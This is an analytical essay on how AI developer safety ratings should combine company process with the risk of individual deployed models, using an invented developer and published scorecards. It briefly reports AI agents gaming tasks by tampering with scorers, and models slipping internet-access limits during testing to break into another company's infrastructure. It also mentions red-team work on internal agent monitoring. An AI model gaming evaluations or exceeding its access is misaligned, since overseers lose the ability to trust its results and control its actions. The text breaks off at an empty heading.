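# Should an AI Developer's Safety Rating Be Limited by Its Riskiest Deployed Model?

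## Company ratings, model assessments and the question between them

Several organisations now grade AI developers on safety, giving each company one letter or number for its policies, governance and safety practice. Others test AI products individually. The results can clash, since a company with careful rules and a serious safety team may still have one bad product on the market. Whoever designs the company grade must then decide how far the good rules make up for the bad product.

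Larkfield is an invented developer with strong governance. A board committee can stop any release, outside testers see each flagship model before launch, and employees have a protected channel for raising concerns. Larkfield also publishes a safety framework, which explains how it will identify and handle severe risks. It has three models in use. Heron is the most capable, and Larkfield protects it with filters, monitoring and identity checks for sensitive work. Plover writes software for business customers and has similar safeguards. Wren is a small, cheap model that runs inside a messaging app and a homework helper, and 60 million people use it every week. Its safeguards are weak. Users can get past most refusals by rephrasing, nobody monitors the conversations, and the age check only requires ticking a box. Larkfield's rules reserve the full safety review for its most capable models, so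 it released Wren after a short internal check.

Two people could give Larkfield very different grades and both have the facts right. Someone who had spent a week reading its policies would probably give it a B+ or better, while someone who had spent an evening talking to Wren, posing as a thirteen-year-old, might give it an F.

### Rating a company and assessing a system

A developer rating is a single grade or score for a whole AI company's safety. For example, in the *AI Safety Index* (2026), an expert panel convened by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute graded nine companies, from a C+ for Anthropic to an F for Mistral.

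A system assessment evaluates the risk or safety of one system, meaning a model as deployed, with its safeguards, access rules and users. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public site run by the AI security firm Gray Swan, comes close to this because it has a separate report for each model, with 78 reports by early December 2026.

The word "system" matters because one model can reach people in very different forms. When the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media reviewed xAI's chatbot Grok in January 2026, it tested the phone app, the website and the chatbot's account on the social network X. The group's *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) rated Grok "Unacceptable", partly because of poor age verification and failing content moderation. Age verification belongs to the product around the model, so a test of the model alone would have missed that problem. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future*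 (2026), which introduced a safety index for individual models, addresses this by testing closed models through their developers' own services. It tests open-weight models, which anyone can download, without added safety filters, because someone determined to misuse them could run them that way.

Developers write system assessments too. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a long safety report on a single model, covers the model's dangerous capabilities as well as monitoring after launch, action against abusive accounts and a trusted-access programme.

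Risk management covered both organisations and individual products long before anyone applied it to chatbots. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites two international standards, ISO 31000 for the risks an organisation faces as a whole and ISO 14971 for the risks of medical devices.

Larkfield is an extreme case, but real developers also have uneven products. Common Sense Media rates OpenAI's ChatGPT 5 "High" risk and the company's video generator, Sora 2, along with its platform, "Unacceptable". Gray Swan measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the scorer instead of doing the work. It found rates of 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported 62.8% for an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the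 worst result in the field.

The test behind those figures has only 25 scenarios, and its margins of error are wide, though hardly wide enough to explain the gap between 8% and 63%. The ranking also changes with the test. As Faisal noted, Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting instructions that an attacker hides in material the agent reads. A cheating rate is also only one part of a system's risk. Still, anyone who wanted to give "Google's models" a single number would have to decide how to handle a spread that wide.

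### The terms, applied to Larkfield

Process means the company's policies, governance, testing routines and decision rules for safety. At Larkfield, that includes the board committee, the outside testing and the channel for employees, but also the rule that let Wren skip the full review.

The safety standard that Ziosi and colleagues follow defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm to people. Inherent risk is the harm a model could do without safeguards. Heron has the highest inherent risk, because a model that can do expert work in biology or computer security can do it for someone who intends harm. Residual risk is what remains after accounting for safeguards, access limits and monitoring. Larkfield has worked hard to reduce Heron's residual risk but has done little for Wren, whose residual risk remains close to its lower inherent risk.

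Exposure is how widely people use a system and how consequential their uses are. Wren is very widely used, with 60 million weekly users. Some of them are children asking about their health, so its uses may be more consequential than Larkfield planned. A model available to only a few hundred researchers could have the same flaws but much lower exposure.

The riskiest deployed system is the one in use with the highest residual risk, which need not be the most capable one. At Larkfield it is Wren, partly by stipulation. In a real company, someone would have to weigh a small chance of a disaster through Heron against a steady run of lesser harms through Wren, and it might not be obvious which was the greater risk.

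Suppose a rater gives Larkfield's process 90 out of 100 and its systems Heron, Plover and Wren 90, 80 and 20, with higher meaning safer. Larkfield's overall score depends on the rule for combining these. An averaging rule lets strength in one place make up for weakness in another, and with equal weights Larkfield gets 70. A minimum rule sets the overall score equal to the lowest one, so Larkfield gets 20. A cap limits the overall score when one result is bad, however good the rest are. If the rater averages as before but allows no company more than 50 while any of its systems scores below 40, Larkfield gets 50.

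The minimum rule and the cap can look like the same idea at two strengths. They behave differently once the scores move, or once a second company comes in:

| Case | Average | Minimum | Average with cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield as it stands | 70 | 20 | 50 |
| Heron improves from 90 to 98 | 72 | 20 | 50 |
| Wren slips from 20 to 12 | 68 | 12 | 50 |
| Larkfield repairs Wren, raising it to 80 | 85 | 80 | 85 |
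| A rival with 40 for process, 40 for two systems and 20 for its worst | 35 | 20 | 35 |

Under the minimum rule, Larkfield ties with a rival that is mediocre at everything, so its good process does not raise its score. The cap leaves Larkfield 15 points ahead, but the capped score stays the same when Wren gets worse, while the minimum falls. The plain average changes in every row, but it falls only slightly when Wren gets worse, and a rater can reduce Wren's effect further through the weights. If process counts for half the total and the three systems share the other half, Larkfield's average rises from 70 to about 77 even though nothing at the company has changed.

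### Who reads the grades

Customers are the most obvious audience and perhaps have the most to lose from misreading a rating. A school that wants a cheap homework helper might see Larkfield's B+ and buy Wren, even though the grade was mostly about other things. *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), from the trade outlet eWeek, warned business buyers that the scores do not certify how individual models behave in production, and that a strong governance score does not show how well a model will resist attack in a particular deployment. It advised buyers to ask the vendor for current test results and incident procedures.

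Lawsuits tend to start from what a product did to somebody, so an investor who takes a good grade as a sign of low legal risk could be wrong. The Future of Life Institute describes a growing number of wrongful-death claims against companies including OpenAI and Google, in which plaintiffs allege that chatbots encouraged or affirmed users' self-harm. Larkfield's board committee might help its lawyers in such a case, but it would not stop a family from suing over Wren.

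Legislators may be tempted instead to judge a company by its documents, because these are what a law can most easily require. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, reports that new legislation increasingly includes these frameworks in reporting requirements. Larkfield's framework deals with severe risks from the most capable models and may not cover Wren at all, so a legislator who sees the framework's high marks might wrongly conclude that the law has the risks from Larkfield's products under control.

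Journalists need a short phrase for company ratings, and "safest AI company" is one. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported letter grades as well as ranks. Anthropic came first, but with only a C+, and Meta rose from sixth to fourth. Meta rose partly because xAI fell from fourth to seventh, so a better rank need not mean a matching gain in safety. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) turned Anthropic's first place into "the safest AI company in the world", then contrasted that title with reports linking the company's technology to a missile strike that killed around 120 girls at a school in Iran. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the military had used the system. Whatever the truth of that case, it concerns one system in one setting, and no company-wide grade could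 settle it.

Ratings may also influence people who work at these companies or are considering it. The Future of Life Institute wants its grades to create reputational pressure, and some of that pressure presumably comes from staff who would rather not work for a company with an F. But an engineer on the Wren team could take Larkfield's B+ as a sign that someone else is handling safety, when the safety staff are all working on Heron.

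### Credit for process, or a ceiling from the worst system

Some people would let Larkfield keep most of its good grade, mainly because a company's processes govern every model it makes, including the next one. A test result applies to only one model and becomes outdated when that model does, and models now change quickly. Gray Swan lists five new model reports dated between 10 and 18 November 2026, three of them for Google models. A company grade based on its worst current model could soon be out of date, while a board committee with the power to stop a release will probably still exist next year.

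They can add that good safeguards depend on how a company works. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI traces the most robust safeguards it tested to more than a year of steady investment in layered defences, which is mainly a habit of the organisation rather than a property of any model. Testers also find only the problems they thought to look for. When something unexpected goes wrong, the response depends on whether employees can report it and whether someone has the authority to act. Larkfield could fix its problem by changing one rule so that every widely used model gets the full review, and this would protect the users of every later Wren. A company without such a process would have to discover the same flaw again with each release.

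The opposing group would let Wren cap Larkfield's grade or determine it entirely, because people are harmed by a company's systems rather than its policies. Identity checks on Heron do nothing for a child who gets dangerous advice from Wren. The 60 million people who use Wren every week may never use anything else Larkfield makes, so for them the company's safety record is Wren's.

This group also distrusts the evidence for good process, much of which comes from the companies themselves. The Future of Life Institute concluded that leaders' reassuring public messages at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from the companies' conduct, which made stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". This finding counts more against promises than against process as a whole, because a careful rater could ignore the promises and still credit outside testing that took place.

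Misuse is another reason to look at the least secure model. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that an attacker whom one model refuses will probably try others, so the security of the whole industry depends heavily on the least secure models available. This argument applies only partly within a single company. Someone whom Heron refuses can turn to Wren, but Wren may not be capable enough to help with the gravest misuse. It may well be capable enough to help with fraud, harassment or making sexual images of classmates.

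The two groups could agree on every fact about Larkfield and still grade it differently, depending on what they think a rating is meant to measure. They also disagree about Wren. Those who would credit process see Wren as an exception that a good process will catch and correct. Their opponents reply that the process has already failed to do this, since Larkfield followed its own rules when it gave Wren a short check and released it to more people than Heron and Plover will ever reach, and the board committee that could have stopped the release did not.

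## Decide what the rating claims to measure

A B+ for Larkfield could mean that its products are unlikely to cause serious harm this year. It could also mean that the company manages risk well, or that outsiders can trust it with the stronger model it is training now. A school buying Wren needs to know about present risk, while a legislator may care more about risk management and the next model.

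One of these claims can be true of a developer while another is false. A start-up with one harmless product and no safety staff poses little risk today, but nobody should trust it with a model that can do expert biology. A well-managed company may sell a system that is so hard to control that it remains dangerous even when the staff do their jobs well.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at the governor's request, usefully advises legislators to base thresholds, the cut-offs that decide whom a law covers, on the law's purpose. A limit on headcount suits a law meant to spare start-ups, test results suit a law against misuse, and the number of users suits a law about large-scale harm. A rater should likewise decide what its rating claims to measure before arguing about a cap, because the case for a cap depends on the claim.

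### Risk from the systems in use now

Let present risk be the chance that at least one of a developer's systems causes a disaster in the coming year, where the rater decides how much harm counts as a disaster. Call the chances for the individual systems p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ. Then:

largest of p₁ … pₙ ≤ chance of at least one disaster ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

The lower limit holds because any year in which the worst system causes a disaster is a year with at least one disaster. The upper limit holds because adding the chances counts twice any year in which two systems cause disasters, so the sum can be too high but never too low. Neither limit depends on whether the systems fail independently.

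Suppose Heron and Plover each have a 0.001 chance of causing a disaster and Wren has a 0.03 chance. Larkfield's risk is then between 0.03 and 0.032. If the three fail independently, the chance of no disaster is 0.999 × 0.999 × 0.97, or about 0.968, so the risk is about 0.032. Wren accounts for nearly all of it, and a rater who reported only Wren's number would understate Larkfield's risk by at most 0.002.

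A larger developer might have a hundred systems at 0.001 and one at 0.03. Its chance of no disaster is 0.999^100 × 0.97, or about 0.88, so its risk is about 0.12, four times that of its worst system. Making the worst system as safe as the others would cut Larkfield's risk from 0.032 to 0.003, but the larger developer's only from 0.12 to about 0.10.

An average is a poor measure of this risk. The average of Larkfield's three chances is about 0.011, which is below even the lower limit. If Larkfield launched 98 more products with a chance of 0.001 each, its average would fall to about 0.0013 while its actual risk rose to 0.12.

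If the rating claims to measure present risk, a developer cannot score higher than its riskiest system. If Wren's score of 20 measures risk on the same scale as the company's grade, then even the cap of 50 is too generous to Larkfield. The minimum rule gives a developer the highest score it could have, which may be far too high for one with a hundred products. Total risk is the better measure because the products' risks add up. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) quotes a provision of the EU's AI Act that calls for checks on both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk. The provision covers the hazards of high-risk systems, not a company's range of products, but the same reasoning applies.

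Real systems rarely fail independently. Several of them may share a filter, so that one trick defeats them all. This lowers the chance of at least one disaster towards the chance for the riskiest system alone, but it also makes disasters more likely to happen together. The expected number of disasters doesn't change, because it is always the sum of the individual systems' chances, which is 0.13 for the larger developer.

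Disasters also differ in severity. If a disaster caused by Heron were a hundred times as bad as one caused by Wren, Heron's 0.001 probability would mean more expected harm than Wren's 0.03, and Heron would be the riskiest deployed system.

Some present risk comes from models that no customer has used. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI models got around limits on their internet access during internal testing and broke into the production infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A rater can add such a risk to the sum. The lower limit still holds, but a rating based only on deployed systems will be too favourable.

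### Process credit already inside the numbers

Suppose Heron would have a 0.02 chance of causing a disaster without safeguards and a 0.001 chance with them. The lower figure already reflects the value of the safeguards, so a rater who then adds points for Larkfield's excellent safeguards process counts the same work twice.

A rival's best model might also have a chance of 0.001, because it is too weak to do much damage. The two models currently pose the same risk to the public, but a bonus for process would give Larkfield the higher rating.

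The earlier average for Larkfield has this fault because it counted process as a fourth score alongside the scores for the three systems. Removing process lowers the average from 70 to about 63, but all the problems with averaging described above remain.

Process deserves credit for anything the system assessment missed. Someone who tests Heron for a week will notice the filters but may not learn that Larkfield can withdraw the model within an hour of a serious report. That ability lowers Heron's residual risk, so the rater should lower Heron's number. Knowledge of a company's habits can also help where test evidence is limited. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, notes that information about governance helps an auditor decide how far to trust other information. In both cases the process changes the estimate for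 a particular system, so it doesn't also need its own line in the rating. It can do little to lower Wren's number, because Wren mostly didn't go through it.

### A bad system as evidence about management

If the rating claims to measure how well a company manages risk, the company's riskiest deployed model does not limit it. A well-run company can release a bad system through bad luck, or because of a flaw nobody knew to look for. But a badly run company is more likely to release one, so a bad system is evidence of bad management, and Bayes' rule gives the weight of that evidence.

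Say the rater has read Larkfield's policies and thinks there is a 0.8 chance that the company is well governed. Say also that a well-governed company of this size has a 0.05 chance of having a system as bad as Wren in use, and a badly governed one has a 0.4 chance. These numbers are invented, but the method works with any others. Out of a hundred companies like Larkfield, eighty are well governed and four of those have such a system. Twenty are badly governed and eight of those have one. Of the twelve companies with a bad system, four are well governed, so the rater's belief should fall from 0.8 to one third:

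(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 0.04 / 0.12 = 1/3

That is a steep fall, but it stops well short of zero. If a well-governed company deserves 90 points and a badly governed one 30, Larkfield's expected score drops from 78 to 50. This happens to match the cap in the earlier example, but unlike that cap, the expected score should change with new evidence.

The rater's judgment of a company's governance should depend on how the bad system came about. If Wren's flaw were a vulnerability to a new kind of attack that no developer had foreseen, the chance of it might be 0.3 at a well-governed company and 0.4 at a poorly governed one, and the rater's belief that the company is well governed would fall only from 0.8 to 0.75. If internal emails showed that staff had warned about Wren and executives had launched it anyway, the first chance might instead be 0.01, and the belief would fall to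 about 0.09. A cap that treats these cases alike ignores most of the rater's evidence about governance.

The number of systems matters too. For a company with three systems, the chances of 0.05 and 0.4 correspond to about 0.017 and 0.157 per system, if systems go bad independently. With thirty systems, the chance of having at least one bad one rises to 0.40 for a well-governed company and 0.99 for a badly governed one. A rater who learns only that such a company has a bad system somewhere should still put the chance of good governance at 0.62. A rater who has checked all thirty and found exactly one bad system should raise the estimate to about 0.97, because a badly governed company would probably have four or five. Failures at real companies tend to cluster, so the true shift would be smaller. But if one bad system can trigger a cap on a management rating, the cap will be hardest on companies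 with many products, including some with good records.

### Trust with the next model

Nobody can test a model that does not exist yet, so a rating of how Larkfield will handle its next model has to rest mostly on evidence about the company. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the fullest argument for looking at companies in this way. The paper is about regulation, particularly which developers a law should cover, so its conclusions do not transfer directly to grades, but many of its reasons bear on what a rater can infer.

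They begin with the weakness of rules that apply to models. Such a rule needs a trigger, usually training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, considered it the most suitable measure then available for identifying models that deserve oversight. But Toner and Fist, summing up a series of expert workshops in 2023, had already expected developers to find creative ways to account for their compute, much as people split large bank transactions to stay under a $10,000 reporting limit.

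Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That same month, OpenAI released o1, which improves its answers by using more computation on each question. The smaller o1-mini outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics, yet the bill almost certainly wouldn't have covered it. Larkfield also uses a training-compute threshold to decide which models get a full safety review, and Wren fell below it.

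Other risks do not belong to any one model. A foreign government might steal an algorithmic secret, an insider might sabotage a safety system, or the company might quietly abolish the committee that guards against both. Two models can also be dangerous together when neither is dangerous alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a company with a highly capable agent that lacks hazardous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has it.

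Some writers compare AI developers with banks and contrast both with drug companies. A drug seldom becomes riskier because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, so American law regulates drugs one by one. A failure in a bank's processes, however, can turn a safe financial product into a risky one overnight. An AI developer is more like a bank because it keeps operating, updating and monitoring its systems after release. Failures can also spread within the company, since a model with dangerous aims might help to build its successors or guard the company's security.

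A law that applied only to developers that had found a dangerous property in a model would also give developers a reason not to look for one. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, as one illustration, covering any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for advanced general AI. Such a company could report on all its systems at regular intervals, which would avoid arguments over when a modified model counts as a new one.

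Developers might respond by splitting into smaller companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat linked firms as one, and that with so few developers at the frontier such a split would be obvious. They find it harder to answer the worry that dangerous abilities will spread to models well behind the frontier, made by companies too small for the law to cover. They maintain that the leading developers would still need special rules, because new kinds of risk will tend to appear at the frontier first, but they admit they have no very good answer for everything behind it.

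*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* made a similar point a few weeks earlier. It advises against generic thresholds for developers because they can miss small but influential developers, such as China's DeepSeek, and include large companies from other industries that are only trying out AI. Counting only spending on AI research excludes those large companies but still misses DeepSeek.

Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, would keep the model as the unit but change the definition. A federal body would define frontier models by their capabilities and update the definition regularly, because a compute threshold meant for a handful of models could cover more than 200 by 2030. That would help with the models that exist at any given time, but not with stolen secrets or abolished committees. *Beyond Training* (2026) takes the middle position that compute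 thresholds are a useful first filter but do not govern what happens after training. The disagreement is narrower than it seems, since US state laws already combine thresholds for models and for developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who call their own argument exploratory, also think a mixed trigger is well worth considering.

Their case supports judging the company when the rating makes a claim about its next model, but it doesn't justify letting good policies make up for Wren. If failures spread, Wren counts for more, because the people and habits that produced it will help produce the next model. With the invented numbers from before, the chance that Larkfield's next release is as bad as Wren rises from about 0.045 before anyone knew about Wren to about 0.11 once the probability that its governance is good has dropped to one third.

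Releases do not all get the same review, so that forecast does not apply equally to all of them. Wren missed the full review because of a gap for small models. It is a very good guide to the next small model like it, but a poor guide to a successor to Heron, which would get the full review. If the board committee had seen Wren's test results and approved it anyway to meet a launch date, Wren would be relevant to every later model, because the same committee will decide on them all. A cap on trust makes sense when the next model will depend on the control that failed. Otherwise the rater could withhold trust only for the kind of release that went wrong.

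### Audits of whole companies

Somebody has to look inside the company to find out which control failed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) proposes that outside auditors with access to confidential information examine each leading developer as a whole. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched a nonprofit called AVERI that month to promote such audits. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) summarizes AVERI's premise as "AI companies should not grade their own homework. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes a research institute that will run some pilots and try to get others started, but does not mainly intend to do the auditing itself. Ball and Ramakrishnan are among the proposal's many co-authors, though it notes that co-authors do not necessarily endorse every claim.

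Brundage and colleagues want to avoid what they call abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about one part of a company and wrong about the whole. Larkfield is an example of one such error, portfolio blindness, in which the auditor finds the flagship well controlled but misses a riskier system elsewhere. An auditor can also test a system whose settings change the following week. Models that are safe separately may be unsafe once a developer connects them to tools and lets them work for hours. A company may also protect its public service well but store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, where a thief could copy them and run the model without any safeguards.

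The proposal has four levels of assurance:

| Level | What the auditor does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Examines one system over weeks or a few months, with limited confidential information |
| 2 | Spends months or more on one or more systems and on company practices, with staff interviews and internal documents |
| 3 | Oversees the company for years, with full access to its models |
| 4 | Verifies continuously, in a way designed to detect deliberate deception |

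Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January, they judged that levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. Since level 1 centres on a single system, a claim about the whole company needs at least level 2.

The levels measure an auditor's confidence in its findings rather than a company's safety. An auditor could be very sure that a company's safeguards are terrible. Published grades would be clearer if they also reported confidence and safety separately, because a B+ based on a few days of reading public documents is less reliable than one based on months inside the company.

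The proposal gives no rule for combining the findings. It calls for research towards an "organizational safety and security case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, about a company's overall risk. An auditor who found both an excellent board committee and a badly protected Wren would have to report both, but would have no formula for turning them into a grade.

Charnock and colleagues describe embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators get access similar to an employee's. Developers have started to allow similar work. In March 2026 one person from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several unknown weaknesses. That summer METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in, though they could not query the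 model involved. The chief executives of both companies have since committed to hosting such evaluators. Charnock and colleagues want the assessments to run continuously and to begin with the monitoring of internal agents, the controls on those agents, and model alignment. Such assessments would reveal a lot about how a company will handle its next model, but they would probably not have found the age check in Wren.

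In December 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by the end of the month. They also aim to have an independent board committee carry out a review by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

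The auditors will also use unsettled methods. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that building evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know remains very hard. Until some of these audits produce findings, a rater judging how far to trust a company with its next model has to rely mainly on the company's public documents and the behaviour of the systems it has already released. Wren therefore counts for more in judging Larkfield than it would if a thorough audit were available.

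## How current lab scorecards combine their evidence

Four published scorecards have graded AI developers from public evidence. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is the broadest. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, scores companies' safety frameworks, and a group of academics at Stanford and other universities scores how much companies disclose. Until 2025, AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman, scored companies' efforts to avert catastrophes. A developer with one badly protected product can do well on any of the four, though for different reasons.

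### From 37 indicators to one letter

The institute chose nine companies mainly by how capable their models were on a public leaderboard, and made sure to include North America, Europe and Asia. Its staff then filled grading sheets with facts about each company from safety reports on individual models, research papers, benchmark results, news stories and a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies returned. The evidence stops at 3 June 2026. The institute can't check most of what companies write about themselves, so it assumes that official reports are true and calls this a significant limitation.

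The sheets have 37 indicators in six domains. Information sharing has ten, current harms has nine and risk assessment has six. Safety frameworks, governance and existential safety, which means preparing for AI that could match or exceed human abilities, have four each. A reviewer on the panel reads everything in a domain and gives each company one letter grade for that domain. Reviewers don't have to score individual indicators. There are no fixed weights, so a reviewer may let one lawsuit outweigh four benchmarks or give it little weight.

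Seven outside experts each graded the domains that matched their expertise. The institute converts their letter grades to the American grade-point scale, where an A is 4.0, a B is 3.0 and an F is zero. It averages the reviewers' scores within each domain and then averages the six domain scores. It evidently rounds down when converting back to letters, because Anthropic's 2.66 is closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3), but the scorecard shows a C+.

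Giving every domain the same weight produces odd weights for individual indicators. If reviewers weighted the indicators within each domain equally, the one for major safety incidents would make up about 2% of the overall grade, while the three on whistleblowing, out of four in the governance domain, would together make up 12.5%. Reviewers can depart from equal weights only within a domain, so they cannot decide that a company's products have done so much harm that its whistleblowing policy no longer matters.

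In the current harms domain, a reviewer's discretion can work much like a cap. The domain includes four collections of safety benchmarks, and xAI's Grok 4.3 matched Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on three and beat it on the fourth. Google DeepMind still got a C for current harms, while xAI got an F. Google's better watermarking may explain a little of that gap, but the panel's comments suggest that most of it comes from Grok's mass production of sexualised images, some of children.

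Averaging the six domain grades reduces a gap of two grade points in one domain to a third of a point overall. A developer with As in five domains and an F for current harms would average 3.33, which is a B+.

One advantage of discretion is that an expert can tell a contained mishap from a catastrophe, while a formula reflects that difference only if its designer anticipated it. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges the tension between letting experts choose their own weights and keeping grades consistent. It also keeps individual grades confidential, so a C for current harms might mean that every reviewer saw moderate problems, or that one saw a disaster and the others did not.

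The written scale for the domain also leaves much to the reviewer's judgment. A company earns a C for "occasional moderate failures" and an F for "widespread failures" with serious harms uncontrolled. One in three of Larkfield's products has serious harms uncontrolled. A reviewer might call that occasional if counting products, but would surely call it widespread if counting users.

### Which models the reviewers see

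All of this assumes that reviewers know about the bad product, and often they won't. The risk assessment domain covers testing of each company's current flagship, and the benchmark results in the current harms domain also come from flagships. Anthropic's flagship was Claude Opus 4.7, OpenAI's was GPT-5.5 and Google DeepMind's was Gemini 3.1 Pro. The index has no comparable tests of the cheaper models these companies also sell.

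The index is not consistent about which model it treats as a company's flagship. xAI's risk assessment sheet describes tests of Grok 4.1, its benchmark scores are for Grok 4.3, and its watermarking and privacy sheets list Grok 4.2. Meta's Muse Spark had no results on any of the four benchmark collections, so the company's D- for current harms must come from other evidence. Anthropic's grade covers the testing of Opus 4.7, which was not its most capable model. Opus 4.7 trailed Claude Mythos Preview on tests of biological sequence design, and the index's introduction presents Mythos as a sign of how far capabilities had come.

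Other models get limited coverage. One indicator covers fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, which can remove its safeguards. For this indicator, the sheets list older models such as Claude 3 Haiku and downloadable families such as Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, but they record only who can retrain these models and with what protections. The military indicator mentions Claude Gov, a set of models for US national security agencies. Google's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, covers its AI products generally and pays most for flaws in flagship ones.

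A model like Wren can affect a company's rating mainly through the indicator for major safety incidents, which is new in this edition. The indicator covers publicly reported incidents with any of a company's AI products, so it included incidents with Grok's image generator, which tests of a chatbot's written answers would have missed. Google DeepMind's entry even includes lawsuits over chatbots from Character.AI, which Google describes as a separate company.

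But a product appears there only after it has done harm, or come close, and somebody has reported it. If Wren gave children dangerous advice for a year and no newspaper noticed, the index would contain nothing about Wren for that year. The record is presumably uneven across companies too, because journalists and lawyers are more likely to find the victims of a very popular product. The institute expects that relying on benchmarks and documented incidents leads it to understate the extent of harm.

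### The AI Safety Index under a minimum rule

Anyone can redo the last step of the calculation from the published letter grades. The table shows the institute's six domain grades and overall results, followed by the unweighted mean and the lowest of the six grades.

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Published result | Mean of letters | Lowest letter |
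|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | C+ (2.66) | 2.55 | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | C (2.28) | 2.10 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | C (2.01) | 1.95 | D |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | D+ (1.32) | 1.05 | F |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | D- (0.88) | 0.57 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | D- (0.87) | 0.68 | F |
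| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | F (0.65) | 0.45 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | F (0.47) | 0.23 | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | F (0.33) | 0.12 | F |

The averages of the printed letter grades are lower than the institute's scores because the institute averages the grades before rounding them down to letters. Rounding can lower a grade most when the letter is an F, which covers everything from zero to just under 0.7. Mistral's six letters add up to 0.7 points, but its published score of 0.33 implies a total of about 2. Rounding can also change the ranking. Z.ai is 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud in the institute's scores but about 0.1 behind when the letters are averaged.

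Under the minimum rule, Anthropic and OpenAI tie at D+, Google DeepMind gets a D and the other six companies fail. The rule's one real advantage is that it keeps the weakest domain visible even when a company's other grades are good. Few people who saw Anthropic's C+ would guess that the panel found "no explicit safety strategy" for advanced AI at any of the three leading companies. Under a minimum rule, such a company could not raise its grade by publishing more documents. The lowest grade is a better headline than the average for someone who thinks that preparing for superhuman AI matters more than everything else in the index.

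The drawbacks are serious, though. Anthropic has better grades than OpenAI in four of the six domains, but its lead disappears. Meta failed one domain and Mistral failed five, yet both get an F. Meta could raise its other five grades to As and still have an F, so anyone at the company arguing for better whistleblower protection couldn't show the board that it would improve the overall grade. Rounding causes some of these problems, and unrounded scores would probably separate at least a few of the six companies at the bottom.

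A minimum rule gives a lot of power to whoever chooses the domains. In the table, every company's lowest letter is its grade for existential safety, in some cases tied with others, so the rule has the same effect as deleting the other five domains. If the institute had left existential safety out, the lowest letters would be C+ for Anthropic, C for OpenAI, C- for Google DeepMind, D- for Meta and F for the rest. The top four would be in the same order as in the published results.

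The minimum also does very little to penalize bad products. The four existential safety indicators cover a company's strategy, its controls on AI used internally, its safety research and its support for outside researchers, and none concerns a product on sale. If the institute gave Larkfield a D+ for existential safety, Wren would affect the minimum only if it lowered the current harms grade below D+. Repairing Wren would not raise Larkfield's result, which might stay the same even if the company launched ten more models like Wren.

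A minimum over domains is therefore different from a minimum over models, which would require a separate grade for each model a company has deployed. The index has one column per company, and the test results in that column come mostly from one flagship model.

The current harms column, which is the closest to product safety, also ranks companies differently from the overall score. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each have a C- in it and Meta has a D-, although Meta's overall score is about one and a half times theirs. Most of the index covers how a company behaves as an organisation, so the overall grade is closer to a rating of management than of products.

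A management rating can work without an automatic cap, but it needs evidence about bad products. Even reviewers with good judgment can't weigh Wren properly if they see test results for Heron but nothing about Wren.

### SaferAI's marks for safety frameworks

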